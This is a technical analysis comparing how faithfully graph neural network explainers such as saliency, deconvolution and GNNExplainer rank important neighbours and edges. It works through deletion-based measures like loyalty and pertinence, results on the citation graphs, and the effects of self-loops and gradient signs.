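GNNExplainer takes about a hundred times as long as saliency or deconvolution, so its scores have to be clearly more faithful to justify the extra time. Two studies that tested faithfulness by deletion seem to conflict. Llorente and colleagues found GNNExplainer the best of the three at identifying important neighbours. Nerini and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's edge scores were barely better than a random ranking, and that deconvolution did much better than saliency.

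### Why deletion suits the question better than planted answers

A deletion test removes the top-ranked neighbours, edges or features a few at a time. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should change early. The test needs only the trained model, so it works on Cora as well as on a synthetic graph.

Another test is to plant a motif in the graphs and check whether the explainer finds it. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, call this plausibility, or agreement with what a person would expect. They distinguish it from fidelity, or agreement with the model's predictions. The model may not use the planted motif, so an explainer can score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

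Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, compared the five-node houses planted in the BA-Shapes graph with the structure a GCN uses. For nodes at the shoulder of a house, the entropy of the GCN's prediction averaged 0.96 with only the house as input and 0.93 with the whole computation graph. For left-shoulder nodes, the triangle or the square inside the house gave the right class with similarly low entropy, so the full house was not the smallest explanation of the model's predictions.

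They also showed that a high score on planted answers can be misleading. For nodes at the top of a house, GNNExplainer scored 0.98 on the usual measure, the probability that a motif edge outranks an edge outside the motif. But the model changed its prediction for 66 per cent of these nodes when they kept only GNNExplainer's six highest-scoring edges. The 0.98 is misleading partly because most edges lie outside the motif and are easy to rank low. A precision-recall measure, which leaves out these easy cases, gave 0.69.

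*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that on some benchmarks a random choice of nodes or edges recovers the planted answer.

### Loyalty and its variants

Llorente and colleagues designed four deletion measures for neighbours. For each target node they sort the neighbours with non-zero scores from highest to lowest, then delete the top 10 per cent, the top 20 per cent and so on. Loyalty at k per cent is the share of the N targets that keep their original class:

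$$l_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_{ki} = \hat y_{oi}\right]$$

Here $\hat y_{oi}$ is the model's original prediction for target i and $\hat y_{ki}$ is its prediction after the deletions. The measure includes wrong original predictions because users also need explanations of mistakes. The target always stays in the graph. Longa and colleagues left a similar measure out of their node-classification tests because removing the explanation could remove the node whose class they wanted to explain.

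Inverse loyalty deletes the lowest-ranked neighbours first. If they were deleted last, the graph would already have lost most of its links, so deleting them would reveal little about them.

Both measures register only changes of class, and many predictions survive the loss of every neighbour. Llorente and colleagues added probability versions, which record the average absolute change in the probability of the original class:

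$$l_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| P_{ki} - P_{oi} \right|$$

They summarise each curve by the area under it, which is the average value over all deletion levels.

| Measure | Deleted first | What it records | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | most important | share of targets keeping their class | lower |
| Inverse loyalty | least important | share of targets keeping their class | higher |
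| Loyalty probabilities | most important | change in the class probability | higher |
| Inverse loyalty probabilities | least important | change in the class probability | lower |

In the three-node network, the neighbours a and b can be removed in only two orders. The original output is 5, and t alone gives an output of 2. A positive output means class one.

| Deleted first | Output after one deletion | Output after both | Area, class kept | Area, probability change |
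|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| b | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.03 |

Gradient×input ranks a first, so it has a loyalty of 0.5 and an inverse loyalty of 1, the best possible values here. Saliency ranks b first, so it has a loyalty of 1 and an inverse loyalty of 0.5. The predicted class returns to its original value once both neighbours are deleted, so the curve can fall below the share of predictions that stay the same when all neighbours are deleted.

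A random ranking scores the same, on average, whether it is used forwards or backwards, so the gap between the loyalty and inverse loyalty areas indicates how much information a ranking contains. PGExplainer, which Llorente and colleagues also tested, scored 0.88 on both for a GCN on Cora, as a random ranking would.

### Results on the citation graphs

The following results are for the models with self-loops, on the test nodes of each graph. Each cell gives the loyalty area, then the inverse loyalty area.

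| Graph and model | Saliency | Deconvolution | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.79 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.97 |
| Cora, GATv2 | 0.67 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.94 | 0.64 / 0.94 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.97 |
| CiteSeer, GATv2 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.96 |
| PubMed, GCN | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.79 / 0.97 |
| PubMed, GATv2 | 0.84 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.97 |

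GNNExplainer has the lowest loyalty in every row, by 0.03 to 0.06. On Cora with a GCN, this means its deletions changed the class of about six more targets per hundred than saliency's did, averaged over the deletion levels. It also matches or beats the gradient methods on inverse loyalty. The inverse loyalty of 0.86 for saliency and deconvolution on CiteSeer is probably a misprint for 0.96, because SmoothGrad scores 0.96 there and is close to both methods on the other GCNs.

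The probability versions are less favourable to GNNExplainer. Here the first number should be high and the second low.

| Graph and model | Saliency | Deconvolution | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.28 / 0.15 |
| Cora, GATv2 | 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.07 | 0.41 / 0.10 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.11 |
| CiteSeer, GATv2 | 0.24 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.08 |
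| PubMed, GCN | 0.22 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.10 |
| PubMed, GATv2 | 0.20 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.06 |

Llorente and colleagues' table shows gradient methods ahead for unimportant neighbours. For important ones, GNNExplainer leads in five rows and ties in the sixth, though its lead is never more than 0.02. The table therefore only partly supports their conclusion, for which they cite both probability measures, that gradient methods are the best at measuring neighbour importance in general. It does support a weaker claim. If the gap between the two areas measures the information in a ranking, saliency leads in five rows and ties in one. Several of these leads are only 0.01, and the study doesn't report the spread between runs.

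GNNExplainer is good at finding important neighbours but worse at finding unimportant ones. Llorente and colleagues suggest that its optimisation gets stuck in local minima when no neighbour has much influence, but the sign of a neighbour's influence may explain more. Deleting a neighbour that counts against the predicted class raises the class probability, and the probability measures count that rise as importance because they use absolute changes. GNNExplainer gives such a neighbour a low score because masking it lowers the loss, so the inverse test deletes it early and records a large change. The class-based measures hardly register these deletions, because removing evidence against a class rarely changes the class. This is an inference from the two tables, but it would account for GNNExplainer doing well on three measures and badly on the fourth.

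Networks without self-loops are a different matter, since there every method that uses gradients misses some neighbours entirely.

### Pertinence

Nerini and colleagues compared eight explainers on ten tasks, made up of a node-level and an edge-level task on each of five graphs, with GCN and GAT models. Their measure of faithfulness, pertinence, compares an explainer's deletion curve with the curves of random rankings:

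$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[C(k) < C_j(k)\right]$$

C(k) is the model's output after k removals in the explainer's order, and $C_j(k)$ is its output after k removals in the j-th random order. K is the number of removals it takes to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100 or the number of edges available. N is between 30 and 100, because the procedure stops once the average is precise enough. A score of 1 means the explainer's order lowered the output faster than every random order at every step, and 0.5 is the nominal score of a random ranking.

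Nerini and colleagues remove edges by deleting them from the computation graph, but they replace feature values with those of a medoid, the most central node of another class, and its neighbours. They rank the target's own features separately. For the neighbours, they take the largest score for each feature and replace that feature at all neighbours together. Feature pertinence therefore measures whether an explainer finds the right words, so edge pertinence is the closer test of whether it finds the right connections.

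The next table gives the node-classification results, averaged over Cora, the GitHub graph and BA-Shapes and over both kinds of model. The last two columns show the average number of changes needed to alter the prediction.

| Explainer | Edge pertinence | Feature pertinence | Edges removed | Features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.61 | 42 | 50 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 0.58 | 40 | 68 |
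| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.61 | 40 | 67 |
| Gradient×input | 0.86 | 0.94 | 38 | 25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 37 | 26 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 43 | 32 |

Deconvolution scores 0.16 higher than saliency on edges and slightly lower on features. GNNExplainer is close to random on edges and close to the best on features. The edge results are similar in the other three task types, where GNNExplainer's edge pertinence is between 0.48 and 0.60 and deconvolution's is between 0.81 and 1.00. The average number of edges removed differs little between methods relative to the spread, which is more than 20 for each method. For many nodes, removing edges cannot change the predicted class, whatever the order, as the loyalty results showed.

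Deconvolution's feature score is low because its formula for a two-layer GCN ranks the words in the same order for every document with the same predicted class, whatever the document contains. Saliency also gives high scores to words that the document lacks, which gradient×input and GNNExplainer score zero. If the medoid also lacks such a word, replacing the word's value with the medoid's changes nothing.

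### The missing sign

Saliency probably does poorly on edges because it takes the absolute value of the gradient. Every edge in these graphs has a weight of 1, so gradient×input scores each edge with the signed gradient. The two methods' edge scores therefore differ only in sign, yet edge pertinence is 0.86 for gradient×input and 0.68 for saliency.

Suppose the output is 10 and three edges contribute 4, 1 and −7 to it. Ranking the edges by signed score puts the 4 edge first, and deleting it lowers the output to 6. Ranking them by absolute score puts the −7 edge first, and deleting it raises the output to 17. A ranking does well on pertinence only if the output falls, so the second ranking fails even though it puts the edge with the largest effect first.

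Captum's defaults fit this explanation. Its saliency method returns absolute gradients unless the user turns that option off. The documentation page for *Input X Gradient* lists no such option. For deconvolution, Captum clips signals only at the ReLUs, so a final score can still be negative.

Nerini and colleagues do not state which options they used, but the absolute value was very probably on. With it off, saliency and gradient×input would produce the same edge scores on an unweighted graph, and their pertinence would differ only because of the randomness of the baseline. Their pertinence differs by 0.18 in node classification and by 0.20 to 0.43 in the other task types. The absolute value may also have caused saliency's deficit, but this is an inference that a rerun with signed saliency could confirm.

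If this is right, deconvolution's lead over saliency on edges has little to do with its ReLU rule. An edge into the target also carries a message in the second layer. That message reaches the class score without passing through a ReLU, so this part of the gradient is the same under every rule. In the three-node network, deconvolution and the plain gradient both give 10 to the edge from a to t and −7 to the edge from b to t. A user can get the same benefit for edge scores from saliency by keeping the sign of the gradient.

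The Ericsson study found no such difference because Llorente and colleagues took absolute values for every gradient method, including deconvolution, so none of these methods kept the sign of its scores. Two of their four measures also count a rise in probability as much as a fall, which suits unsigned scores.

GNNExplainer's results differ for another reason. The Ericsson study used a node mask, which acts on features and so is closer to the feature mask (which scored 0.90) than to the edge mask (0.54).

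### Why GNNExplainer's edge mask does poorly

GNNExplainer trains its mask with gradients that pass through the whole model, and only the mask's starting point is random. Nerini and colleagues are therefore not quite right to attribute its weaker results to a lack of access to the model's internals, which they say forces it to rely on random perturbations.

He, Rafiey and colleagues give a better-supported reason, which is that the mask depends on the sign of an edge's gradient and hardly at all on its size. They proved this for a binary classifier, one edge at a time and without the penalties. The best mask value is 1 if the output keeps rising as the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if the output keeps falling. An edge that adds 0.1 to the output therefore has the same best mask value as one that adds 5.

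One experiment compared GNNExplainer's mask with a crude rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient exceeds a tiny threshold and 0 otherwise. The graphs had 2,000 nodes, ten red, ten blue and the rest grey, and a one-layer linear model predicted whether a node had more red or blue neighbours. The cosine similarity between the two masks, which is 1 when they are proportional, averaged 0.998. It was 0.85 for a four-layer model that predicts the distance to an infected node, and 0.96 for one example node in Cora.

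In the red-and-blue experiment, GNNExplainer gave scores near zero both to edges that counted against the prediction and to edges that did not matter, because its size penalty pushed the irrelevant ones down. He, Rafiey and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of edge by running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class and subtracting the second mask from the first. The resulting scores had a similarity of 0.97 to the plain edge gradients, which take one backward pass to compute.

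Ignoring size cannot fully explain a pertinence of 0.54, since a ranking that puts every helpful edge ahead of every harmful one should score well above a random ranking. Another likely cause is that Nerini and colleagues took feature and edge scores from the same runs. Once the feature mask keeps the class probability high, the class term depends little on the edges, so the penalties and the random start largely determine the edge values. Running GNNExplainer with only an edge mask would show how much this matters.

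### Objections to deletion tests

The most common objection to deletion is that it creates graphs unlike the training data. A model may behave erratically on such a graph, so the change in its output may reflect the unusual input rather than the importance of what was deleted. *GInX-Eval* (2023) proposes retraining the model on graphs with the edges already removed, and found that gradient methods ordered edges poorly. However, the retrained model can learn to get the same information from the remaining edges, and it is not the model that the user wants to explain.

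The objection is weaker for citation graphs than for molecules, because deleting a citation leaves a document with one link fewer, and the training graph has many documents with few links. Comparing against random deletions, as pertinence does, also weakens the objection, because deleting in random order produces damaged graphs too.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) offers evidence in favour of removal-based scores. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules, explainers' scores for combined necessity and sufficiency had a high positive rank correlation with their scores against the planted answers. This is reassuring where the model uses the motif, but it cannot settle the cases where the model uses something else, which are the reason for preferring removal-based scores.

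Ties lower pertinence scores in particular, because Nerini and colleagues count a tie between the explainer's curve and a random one as a failure. In the example with contributions of 4, 1 and −7, all orders end with the same graph, so the last step is always a tie. Random orders often match the explainer's at earlier steps too. The best possible ranking scores only 0.44, the ranking by absolute value 0.11 and a random one 0.22 on average. A score below 0.5 therefore need not mean that a ranking is worse than random, as Nerini and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing explainers on the same targets is safer than comparing them with 0.5. GNNExplainer's 0.54 on edges may be somewhat better than it looks, but it is still far below the 0.86 of gradient×input on the same graphs.

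Removing a feature also requires choosing a value to replace it. A zero in a bag of words still carries information, because it means the word is absent. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explainers, keeps the features in the explanation fixed and averages the model's prediction over possible values of the rest. Nerini and colleagues use medoids, which are realistic but provide only one alternative per class. If a class consists of several distinct clusters, its medoid may resemble none of the nearby alternatives, and replacements chosen at random can then do almost as well as those chosen by the explainer.

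The difference between deleting an edge and only blocking its message limits edge gradients and also affects deletion tests. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, proved that the two are equivalent in networks that simply add up their messages, such as the three-node network. They can differ in GCN and GATv2.

Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of integrated gradients for edges, one for each kind of removal, and scored each version's edge ranking under both kinds. They used GCN and GATv2 models that classify whole graphs. In nine of eleven combinations of dataset and model, each ranking did better under the kind of removal it was built for. A deletion score therefore partly measures whether the explainer and the test define removal the same way. Breaking ties between edge scores at random in twenty different ways did not change which ranking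 did better in any combination.

PyTorch Geometric's edge masks block messages, while Nerini and colleagues delete edges, so the mismatch applies to this comparison. When Di Mauro and colleagues scored fixed GNNExplainer rankings under both kinds of removal, the results differed in seven of the eleven combinations, but not always in the same direction. On one synthetic dataset with a GCN, the direction depended on whether they used the class score or the class probability. The edge gradients use the same kind of mask and are also affected, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain why GNNExplainer trails gradient×input by 0.32.

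## Networks without self-loops

The deletion results so far for the citation graphs come from models with self-loops. In these models, a neighbour's features always have a path to the output, because they reach the target in the first layer and the target's self-loop carries them through the second. Without self-loops, saliency, deconvolution and GNNExplainer can all give a score of exactly zero to a neighbour whose removal changes the prediction.

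### A neighbour with a zero gradient

In the three-node network, the neighbours a and b link only to the target t. Without self-loops, each receives only t's feature of 1 in the first layer and contributes 2 to t in the second, so the output is 4. In the first layer, t also receives the features of a and b, but its second-layer update does not use its first-layer state, so those features never reach the output.

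| Change to the network | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 4 |
| a's feature set to 0 | 4 |
| a deleted | 2 |
| a and b deleted | 0 |

The gradient is 4 for t and 0 for a and b, under both the plain rule and deconvolution. It measures the effect of changing a node's features, and a's features do not affect the prediction here. But deleting a removes one of the two routes by which t's own feature returns to t, and a feature gradient does not measure this. Zero is therefore the right score for a if the user wants to know which nodes' features the model uses, but not if the user wants to know which links the prediction depends on.

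Llorente and colleagues describe the same case, a neighbour that a two-layer network can reach only through the target. Such a neighbour need not be a dead end. For a target i and a neighbour j, the gradient in a two-layer GCN contains only terms with the factor

$$\hat A_{ik}\, \hat A_{kj}$$

where k is a node linked to both. If i and j have no neighbour in common, there is no such node and the gradient is zero, however many other links j has. Those other links make j more important, since it then also brings i the features of documents two steps away.

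GCN's degree factors make the effect of a deletion harder to see. With these factors, the output of the three-node network is 2. Deleting node a leaves it at 2, because t now has only one link and the message from b counts double. Only deleting both neighbours brings the output to 0.

The returning features can be a large part of what a node receives. In *The Self-Loop Paradox*, Lampert and Scholtes (2023) counted the two-step walks that end at a node and the share of them that also start there. In a graph where every node has four neighbours, 4 of 16 such walks return to their start. With self-loops, the share falls to 5 of 25. They proved that self-loops also lower the share on average in random graphs with a given set of degrees, and found the same effect in 13 of 23 real graphs. A feature gradient attributes all the returning features to the target node and none to the neighbours that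 pass them back.

Which features have no path to the output depends on the number of layers. With three layers, the features of a can travel to t, back to a and to t again, so a gets a non-zero gradient. In the three-node network, t's own feature then has no path to the output.

### Neighbours that the explainers miss

Llorente and colleagues measured how much this matters on the citation graphs. For models without self-loops, they deleted every neighbour that an explainer gave a non-zero score. They then compared the share of targets that kept their original class with the share that kept it after losing all their neighbours.

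| Neighbours deleted | Cora, GCN | Cora, GATv2 | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, GATv2 | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero for saliency | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Non-zero for deconvolution | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Non-zero for GNNExplainer | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| All | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

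A target with no neighbours and no self-loop receives no messages, so its output comes from the bias terms alone and every such target gets the same class. The last row is the share of targets that the model had already put in that class. An explainer that finds every neighbour the model uses should match this share. On the GCNs, all three explainers differ from it by 33 to 55 percentage points. On the GATv2 models, the gap is at most 12 points.

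On CiteSeer and PubMed, the figures of 0.75 and 0.76 for GCNs without self-loops are close to the 0.76 and 0.81 for GCNs with self-loops and no neighbours. The target's own features may explain both results, reaching the output through the overlooked neighbours in the networks without self-loops and through the self-loop in the others.

GNNExplainer misses the same neighbours as saliency because Llorente and colleagues used a node mask, which multiplies features. Changing the mask value of a neighbour like a does not change the output, so the gradient for that mask value is zero, and PyTorch Geometric then sets the neighbour's score to zero. In the table for the three-node network, setting a's feature to 0 left the output at 4, so a method that altered features without computing gradients would also miss a. This suggests a cause other than the use of gradients, which Llorente and colleagues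 blame.

PGExplainer, which scores edges, matched the last row on every graph and model. This is easy to do because its scores are almost never exactly zero, and a random ranking would also match. On the three GCNs, its loyalty (the share of targets that keep their class as the top-ranked neighbours are removed first) was 0.76, 0.80 and 0.74, and its inverse loyalty was 0.73, 0.73 and 0.72. Loyalty should be lower than inverse loyalty, so PGExplainer's ranking was slightly worse than a random one.

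### Why GATv2 models lose less

Llorente and colleagues do not explain why the GATv2 models fare better, but the layer's formula suggests a reason. Brody and colleagues designed the layer so that the weight a target gives each neighbour depends on the target's own state. After the first layer, that state contains the neighbours' features, so a change in j's features shifts the attention weights in the second layer and therefore the output. This cannot happen in a GCN, where the node degrees fix the weights.

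This route fails, and the gradient is still zero, if the target has a single neighbour and that neighbour has no other links, because the softmax gives a lone neighbour a weight of 1 whatever its score. This is consistent with the remaining gaps for saliency, which shrink as the average number of neighbours per document rises, from 11 points on CiteSeer (2.7 neighbours) to 3 on Cora (3.9) and none on PubMed (4.5). Three graphs are too few to confirm this explanation.

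The gradient is also zero if all the neighbours send the same message, as a and b would in the three-node network. And the target's state cancels out in the softmax if the LeakyReLU multiplies all the neighbours' scores by the same factor. Suppose the LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, the target adds 1 to every score, and two neighbours add 3 and 0. The scores are 4 and 1. If the target's term rises to 2, they become 5 and 2, and the weights stay at 0.95 and 0.05. If the neighbours' terms are −3 and 0 instead, the same rise moves the scores from −0.4 and 1 to −0.2 and 2, and the weights from 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.10 and 0.90.

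Even where the gradient is not zero, it measures only how j's features shift the attention weights, so the score still omits the message that j returns to the target. In a GATv2 model, j can therefore have a non-zero score that has little to do with the effect of deleting j.

### Rankings without self-loops

The rankings on one graph support this. Each cell gives the loyalty area (lower is better), then the inverse loyalty area (higher is better).

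| Graph and model | Saliency | Deconvolution | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.94 |
| Cora, GATv2 | 0.58 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.79 | 0.56 / 0.80 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.96 |
| CiteSeer, GATv2 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
| PubMed, GCN | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.97 |
| PubMed, GATv2 | 0.58 / 0.81 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.71 |

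On CiteSeer with GATv2, deleting the neighbours that saliency and deconvolution rank least important changes more predictions than deleting those they rank most important, so their rankings are backwards. GNNExplainer does about as well as a random ranking in the same setting. On Cora and PubMed, saliency and deconvolution rank neighbours well for GATv2.

Llorente and colleagues delete only neighbours with non-zero scores, so the GCN rows compare the explainers only on the neighbours they found. GNNExplainer leads in every one of these rows, and by most on PubMed. Its average there is 0.77, almost the same as the 0.76 that remains after the last deletion, so nearly all the changes of class must come from deleting the first few neighbours it picks.

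With GATv2 on PubMed, GNNExplainer loses its lead. Its loyalty is 0.70, against 0.58 for saliency, and its inverse loyalty is almost the same as its loyalty, as it would be for a random ranking. The probability versions of these measures, for which loyalty should be high and inverse loyalty low, give the same result.

| Graph and model | Saliency | Deconvolution | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
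| Cora, GCN | 0.24 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.17 |
| Cora, GATv2 | 0.46 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.47 / 0.23 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.11 |
| CiteSeer, GATv2 | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.24 |
| PubMed, GCN | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.13 |
| PubMed, GATv2 | 0.40 / 0.18 | 0.39 / 0.19 | 0.32 / 0.26 |

SmoothGrad did best on PubMed with GATv2, with a loyalty of 0.54 and an inverse loyalty of 0.85. Llorente and colleagues do not discuss GNNExplainer's failure there. One possible cause is its size penalty, which pushes every mask value down. Saliency can rank neighbours by very small gradients, but when GNNExplainer's signal is equally weak, the random starting values of the mask may decide the order. This does not explain why GNNExplainer kept its lead on Cora.

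### Scoring the edge instead of the features

An edge score should identify the neighbours that feature scores miss, because the edge carries the returning message. He, Rafiey and colleagues write the gradient for an edge in one layer as a product of three factors. The first is how fast the output changes with the receiver's state after that layer, and the second is how fast that state changes with the sender's. The third is the sender's state when it sends the message, which includes what it has received from its own neighbours. For the second-layer edge from a to t in the three-node network, the factors are 1, 2 and 1. Their product is 2, which equals the drop in output from deleting a. The edge from t to a also scores 2, because the message must travel in both directions, so adding the two scores would count the same drop twice.

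GNNExplainer's edge mask should also identify node a. With all mask values at 0.5, the class term pushes the value for the edge from a to t up with a gradient of about 0.27, while PyTorch Geometric's size penalty pushes it down with a gradient of only 0.005. The library checks edges and nodes separately for zero gradients, so a run with both masks could assign zero to node a and a high score to its edge.

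In a GATv2 model, an edge mask can detect a neighbour even when it is the node's only one. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that PyTorch Geometric's mask multiplies the message after the softmax, so lowering the mask weakens the message. If the mask scaled the attention score before the softmax, it would have no effect on an only neighbour, because the softmax would still give that neighbour a weight of 1.

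An edge's score still does not always predict the effect of deleting it. With GCN's degree factors, the edges from a and b to t each score 1, although deleting a alone changes nothing. Di Mauro and colleagues proved that, in the first layer of a network that sums its messages, the difference between deleting an edge and blocking its message comes entirely from changes in the weights of the remaining messages. In untrained networks on a small graph, this difference reached 0.605 in the class score for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2.

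Llorente and colleagues did not score edges with GNNExplainer, so the claim that an edge mask would close the gap is based on the formulas. They could test it by giving each edge's score to the node that sends the message, as they did for PGExplainer. Finding a neighbour is easier than ranking it, however, and the signed edge gradient is the better candidate for ranking, since it far outperformed GNNExplainer's edge scores in Nerini and colleagues' tests.

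### Should users avoid gradient methods?

Llorente and colleagues advise against using gradient-based explainers to judge how important neighbours are in networks without self-loops. This advice is sound for feature scores on a GCN, because the explainer leaves out every neighbour that shares no neighbour with the target, and more optimisation steps or a different random seed would not change this.

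The rule is too broad to apply to gradients in general. Edge gradients capture the returning message, while feature masking misses it with or without gradients. The study also offers no good replacement, since PGExplainer finds all the neighbours but ranks them badly. For GATv2 models, saliency did well on Cora and PubMed but failed on CiteSeer. A user could run the study's check, which compares the effect of deleting all neighbours with non-zero scores to the effect of deleting all neighbours. But this check doesn't test the ranking, and on CiteSeer saliency wrongly ranked even the neighbours it had found.

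The problem occurs only in layers that drop a node's own state. It does not arise in GCN or GATv2 layers with PyTorch Geometric's default settings. Lampert and Scholtes note that GraphSAGE and GIN layers handle a node's own features separately from its neighbours'. In a two-layer network of either type, a neighbour's features can reach the target in the first layer and stay there through the second without a self-loop.

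## Agreement between the methods

Saliency and deconvolution got almost the same deletion scores on the citation graphs. Llorente and colleagues conclude from this that there is "almost no difference" between the explanations of gradient-based methods. Similar scores are not enough evidence for that, because two methods can score equally and still rank the neighbours differently or pick different neighbours as the few most important.

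Suppose a target has four neighbours, each of which adds 2 to the class score. Deleting them one at a time, in any order, lowers the score from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and 0. Every ranking therefore gets the same result on a deletion test, even opposite rankings. Llorente and colleagues acknowledge that all methods would give identical results if all neighbours were equally important.

### Measuring agreement

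Rank correlation compares two complete rankings. For n items without ties, the usual version, Spearman's, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Top-k overlap is the share of one method's k highest-ranked items that are also among the other's. The Jaccard index is a stricter variant, which divides the number of shared items by the number of items on either list.

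Two rankings can have a high rank correlation but little overlap in their top nodes. If two rankings of ten nodes are identical except that the top two nodes swap places with the next two, the correlation is 0.90 but the top-2 overlap is zero, so a user who reads only the top two nodes would get completely different explanations.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lists six measures of agreement that Krishna and colleagues introduced. They include rank correlation, top-k overlap, sign agreement (the number of shared top-k items whose scores have the same sign) and pairwise rank agreement (the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order).

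The results on graphs depend strongly on which nodes are compared. A rank correlation over all 2,708 Cora nodes would be close to 1 for almost any two methods, because both give zero to every node outside the computation graph. Restricting the comparison to direct neighbours avoids this, but Cora documents have an average of only 3.9 neighbours, and two random rankings of four neighbours share, on average, three quarters of their top three. Any overlap figure therefore needs a random baseline.

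The other choice is how to turn edge scores into node scores. Llorente and colleagues give each edge's score to the sending node, while *BAGEL* splits it equally between the two nodes. Suppose neighbour p sends the target a message scored 4 and has no other links. Neighbour q sends the target a message scored 3 and receives two messages scored 2 each from its own neighbours. The first rule gives p 4 and q 3, and the second gives p 2 and q 3.5, so the two rules rank p and q in opposite orders.

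### The three-node network side by side

In the three-node network, the output is 5. Deleting node a changes it to −6 and deleting b changes it to 12. The methods score the two neighbours as follows:

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Ranked first | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 4 | 5 | b | effect of a small change in the neighbour's feature, in either direction |
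| Deconvolution | 4 | 4 | tie | number of paths from the neighbour to the target |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | a | effect of a small change, counting only active units with positive signals |
| Gradient×input | 8 | −10 | a | what the neighbour's feature adds to the output |
| GNNExplainer, class term only | 1 | 0 | a | whether keeping the feature makes class one more likely |
| Drop in output when the node is deleted | 11 | −7 | a | what the neighbour's presence adds to the output |

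Saliency is the right method for finding where a small error in the data would change the output most, which is at b. Finding which neighbour supports class one requires a signed score or GNNExplainer, and both pick a. The absolute value of gradient×input also ranks b first, by 10 to 8, although deleting a has the larger effect. Deconvolution scores a and b equally because its scores here reflect only the links.

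The rank correlation between methods depends on whether the target is included with its two neighbours. Saliency and guided backpropagation have a correlation of −1 over the neighbours alone and 0 with the target included. Saliency ranks the target first, while guided backpropagation ties it with a. For saliency and deconvolution, the correlation is undefined over the neighbours alone, because deconvolution ties them, and 0.87 with the target included.

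The row for GNNExplainer leaves out the penalties. When they are included, a node mask leaves the order of a and b mostly to the random start, but an edge mask ranks a above b. If the four edges between different nodes start at 0.5 and the self-loops stay at full strength, the output is 2.25. The class term then pushes the edge from a to t up with a force of 0.86 and the edge from b to t down with a force of 0.81, while the size penalty is only 0.005.

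### When GNNExplainer reduces to a sign

He, Rafiey and colleagues explain mathematically why GNNExplainer and gradient methods should partly agree. They start with a network of one layer that adds up its messages and has no bias terms or nonlinear functions. It chooses between two classes, and a sigmoid turns its output $z_v$ for node v into the probability of the predicted class. This output is a sum of gradient×input scores, one for each neighbour:

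$$z_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_u} \cdot x_u$$

GNNExplainer's mutual-information objective is provably highest when the explanation consists of exactly those neighbours whose gradient×input is positive. The best explanation makes the predicted class as probable as possible, and that probability rises with the sum of the included neighbours' gradient×input values. The sum is largest when the explanation includes every neighbour with a positive value and leaves out every neighbour with a negative one.

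In this model, gradient×input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and the effect of removing an edge all give the same scores. GNNExplainer keeps only the signs of these scores, so it should agree with the other methods on which neighbours support the prediction but not on how those neighbours rank.

In deeper networks, the sign rule is proved only for edges whose gradient keeps the same sign over the full range of mask values. The three-node network has two layers and ReLUs, but it meets a similar condition for the neighbours' features. The slope of the output with respect to a's mask value is always 8 or 10, and the slope with respect to b's is always between −12 and −8. The class term therefore favours keeping a and dropping b, which agrees with the signs of their gradient×input scores, 8 and −10.

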